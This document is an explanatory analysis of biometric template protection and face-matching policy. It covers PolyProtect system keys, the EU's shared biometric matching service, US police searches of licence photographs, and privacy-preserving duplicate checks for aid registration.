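The PolyProtect tests are too small to measure a false match rate of one in 100 million. The largest collection has 3,370 photographs of 337 people, which gives about 5.7 million pairs of photographs of different people. At that rate, the expected number of false matches is 0.06.

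### What a system key gives up

Templates transformed with a system key are linkable within the system by design. Anyone who copies the table can find people who registered twice. If they also have the key, they can use a portrait to search for someone, transforming it once instead of once for each registered person.

The agency can replace one template if a personal key leaks, but it has to recapture everyone's face if the system key leaks. Many of those people may have left the camp where they registered.

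A thief may be able to work out the key without stealing it. If they register before copying the table, it will include a template of their own face. They can then try all 120 possible orders of PolyProtect's exponents. For each order, the template's 255 numbers give 255 linear equations in which the only unknowns are the five coefficients, so the thief can solve for them. The answer would be approximate if they used a different photograph from the enrolled one. If each person had their own key, this attack would reveal only the thief's.

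Separate systems, such as a food programme and a clinic, can still use separate keys, so a person's two templates should not match. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues did not measure how well this works. The keys that pass their selection rely heavily on exponent 2, which has only five possible positions, so two such keys have roughly a one-in-five chance of agreeing. With personal keys, this would affect one person, but with system keys it would affect everyone enrolled in both systems. A tester whom both operators trust should therefore compare the two keys before either enrols anyone.

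### The EU's shared biometric matching service

Some governments deliberately build systems that link people across databases. In the EU, the shared biometric matching service, run by the agency eu-LISA, compares fingerprints and faces across databases for borders, visas, asylum and policing. Its legal basis is *Regulation (EU) 2019/817*, which covers borders and visas, and its companion, *Regulation (EU) 2019/818*, which covers police, justice and asylum.

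| Database | Whom it covers | Connection to the service |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Information System (VIS) | Visa applicants | Since May 2025 |
| Entry/Exit System (EES) | Non-EU visitors on short stays | Since May 2025 |
| Eurodac | Asylum seekers and people who crossed the border irregularly | Since June 2026 |
| Schengen Information System (SIS) | People under alerts, such as those who are wanted, missing or required to leave | In design in February 2026 |
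| ECRIS-TCN | Non-EU nationals with criminal convictions in the EU | Planned for 2026 |

A sixth database, ETIAS, will hold travel permits for visitors who do not need a visa. It will contribute names and passport details, but no biometrics, to the wider linking project. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported another postponement in August.

#### What it stores

The EU's biometric matching service keeps all the templates in one place. Each template is labelled with its source database and includes a reference to the person's record there. The images stay in the Schengen Information System (SIS) or in a common identity repository, which creates one file for each person in the other databases. The service must delete a template when the underlying data is deleted. It held 400 million templates at its launch, according to Biometric Update's *EU launches interoperable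 biometric matching service for border control*.

The regulation requires operators to keep templates from different databases "logically separated". This separation helps control who may see which record, but it doesn't make the templates unlinkable, since the service exists to compare them. The preamble also says that "reversing the extraction process" should not be possible. Ordinary embeddings would not meet this requirement, because attackers can rebuild faces from them. The regulation does not specify how to protect the templates.

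#### How it will detect false identities

When an official creates or updates a record, the service is meant to compare the new template with those from the other databases. A component called the multiple-identity detector then records the result as a coloured link. If the biometrics match, the link is white when the names are the same or similar and yellow when they differ. An official has to investigate each yellow link, and changes it to white if there is a good explanation or to red if the person appears to be using several identities without justification. A green link means an official has decided that two similar records belong to different people.

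At a border, the official must start the check in the traveller's presence, let them explain, and finish within 12 hours where possible. A red link cannot be the only basis for a legal penalty, and the authority must normally tell the person about the link. However, any authority with access to at least one of the databases can see that the link exists.

#### Who may search it

Border, visa and asylum authorities can search with biometrics for the purposes set by law for each database. Police may also search the common repository to identify someone who has no credible documents, whose identity is in doubt, or who refuses to cooperate. A national law must allow the search, and the person must be present when the check begins. Police may not run these searches on children under 12 unless it is in the child's best interests.

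National investigators and Europol, the EU's police agency, follow a separate procedure for terrorism and other serious crimes. They need reasonable grounds in a specific case to run a search. The search first shows only which database holds a match, and they then have to request the full record.

#### How far the rollout has got

The service began on 19 May 2025, the date set in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/875* (2025). It initially served the visa and entry databases, eu-LISA reports. On 12 June 2026, the agency connected a new version of Eurodac that handles face images as well as fingerprints (eu-LISA, *New Eurodac enters operation*). The database malfunctioned that day during an update, according to Reuters' *EU asylum database malfunctions on migration pact launch day* (2026).

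The June launch was the first phase, and eu-LISA (2026) does not list the multiple-identity detector among the components that went live. In February, eu-LISA's *Outlook 2026* described the connection to SIS as still in design. Links to national police databases of face images are due from mid-2027.

### The case for linking, and against it

EU lawmakers argue that officials cannot detect a false identity by looking at one database. Someone might claim asylum under one name and apply for a visa under another, with nothing suspicious in either record. Comparing biometrics across databases can reveal this. It can also help honest travellers whose records seem to conflict, and identify disaster victims. Using a separate key for each database would prevent these comparisons.

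Critics object to the scale and to the growing number of uses. *Roadmap for interoperability* (2026), a critical account of the project, calls the result a "super-database" and puts the original budget for its face recognition system at €300 million. The European Policy Centre (2025) notes that Eurodac began in 2003 as a way to decide which country should examine an asylum claim. eu-LISA now also lists tracking irregular migration, helping with returns, and allowing searches by police and Europol among Eurodac's functions.

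The history of Eurodac supports the critics' concern. The limits on the matching service are access rules, which lawmakers can change without altering the templates. Most of the people the service covers are not EU citizens and cannot vote for those lawmakers, and many cannot realistically refuse to give their biometrics.

False matches are a further risk. If a database held 400 million faces of different people, one search at a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 400 false matches. The real total includes fingerprints, which can rule out many false matches, but a search by face alone would need an extremely strict threshold. Each remaining error could lead to the interrogation of an innocent person.

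### Driving licence photographs in police searches

American driving licence photographs are a documented case of governments reusing face images. States take the photographs to issue licences, and many use face recognition on them to catch people who apply for a second licence under another name. The same software can search the photographs for anyone whose picture an investigator supplies.

In June 2019, the US Government Accountability Office told Congress that an FBI unit could search more than 641 million photographs, including licence photographs from 21 states. The next month, records obtained by Georgetown University researchers showed that immigration officers had requested face searches of licence photographs in Utah, Vermont and Washington. All three states let people without legal immigration status obtain a licence or driving permit. Immigration officers could now find these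 people using photographs they had given the state in order to drive legally.

Police have a reasonable argument for access when they have only a photograph of a suspect in a serious crime. But a search covers the faces of millions of drivers who are not suspects and had no say in the new use.

The United States may soon use European face images as well. It wants access to fingerprints and face images in the national police databases of countries whose citizens can visit without a visa, and has set a deadline of 31 December 2026. According to *Roadmap for interoperability*, this will probably include a German police file with nearly eight million photographs, mostly of asylum seekers and people required to leave. *EU sends US biometric border-sharing deal to Council as deadline looms* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in September the EU sent a proposed framework for mutual searches to the Council.

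### Choices for a designer

A designer can limit what a duplicate check reveals. In one version of Janus, the registration desk holds encrypted templates and the aid organisation's headquarters holds the decryption key. The desk computes encrypted distances between the newcomer and everyone on file, and hides them with random numbers before headquarters decrypts them. The desk and headquarters then run a joint calculation that gives the desk only a yes or no on whether the newcomer is already on file. Checking a newcomer against 8,000 people, with four fingerprints per person, took 4.4 seconds of computation. EdalatNejad and colleagues used random data in place of real biometrics, so they measured the speed but not the accuracy.

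Even a yes-or-no answer can be dangerous, because anyone who controls the desk can find out whether a particular person is registered. EdalatNejad and colleagues point to the Taliban, who used biometric devices left behind by the US Army to identify Afghans who had worked with it. Headquarters can therefore block all searches if an armed group seizes a Janus desk.

The agency could also use separate keys for separate purposes. One template, made with a system key and kept on an isolated machine, would be used to find duplicates. Another, made with a personal key and stored on the person's card, would be used to collect food. Someone who stole a card would then learn nothing about the duplicate check. The agency should also use a new system key for each programme, so that a list from one region does not become a register of everyone it has ever helped.

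The agency must keep the linkable templates until it has finished checking for duplicates, because each new registrant has to be compared with everyone who registered earlier. Deleting them afterwards suits a programme with a fixed registration period. After the last day, the agency would resolve the duplicates, delete the templates made with the system key, and destroy the key and any backups. It could not check latecomers in the same way.

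Some programmes can avoid biometrics. Identity documents work where people have them, but refugees often don't, and community leaders can't always remember who registered months ago. *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) instead compares details such as names and dates of birth. Each organisation turns its records into strings of bits, so that similar records give similar strings. A cryptographic protocol then finds the close pairs without revealing the other records, and staff check each pair by hand.

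Rausch and colleagues designed this for up to about 100,000 people on file, and at that scale it takes three hours. It missed 0.6% of duplicates in artificial data with realistic spelling and date errors. They warn that it is unsuitable where people can lie about their details undetected, so it would catch Sam's second registration only if someone checked his new name.

An agency should also estimate how many people register twice before it decides whether to check for duplicates. Rausch and colleagues cite estimates as high as 15%, which would be 1,500 of 10,000 registrations. Comparing all 10,000 faces with one another takes about 50 million comparisons, which would produce about 50 false matches at a false match rate of one in a million. If only 0.5% of registrations were duplicates, there would be about as many false matches as real ones, and the agency might do less harm by skipping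 the check and handing out 50 extra rations.
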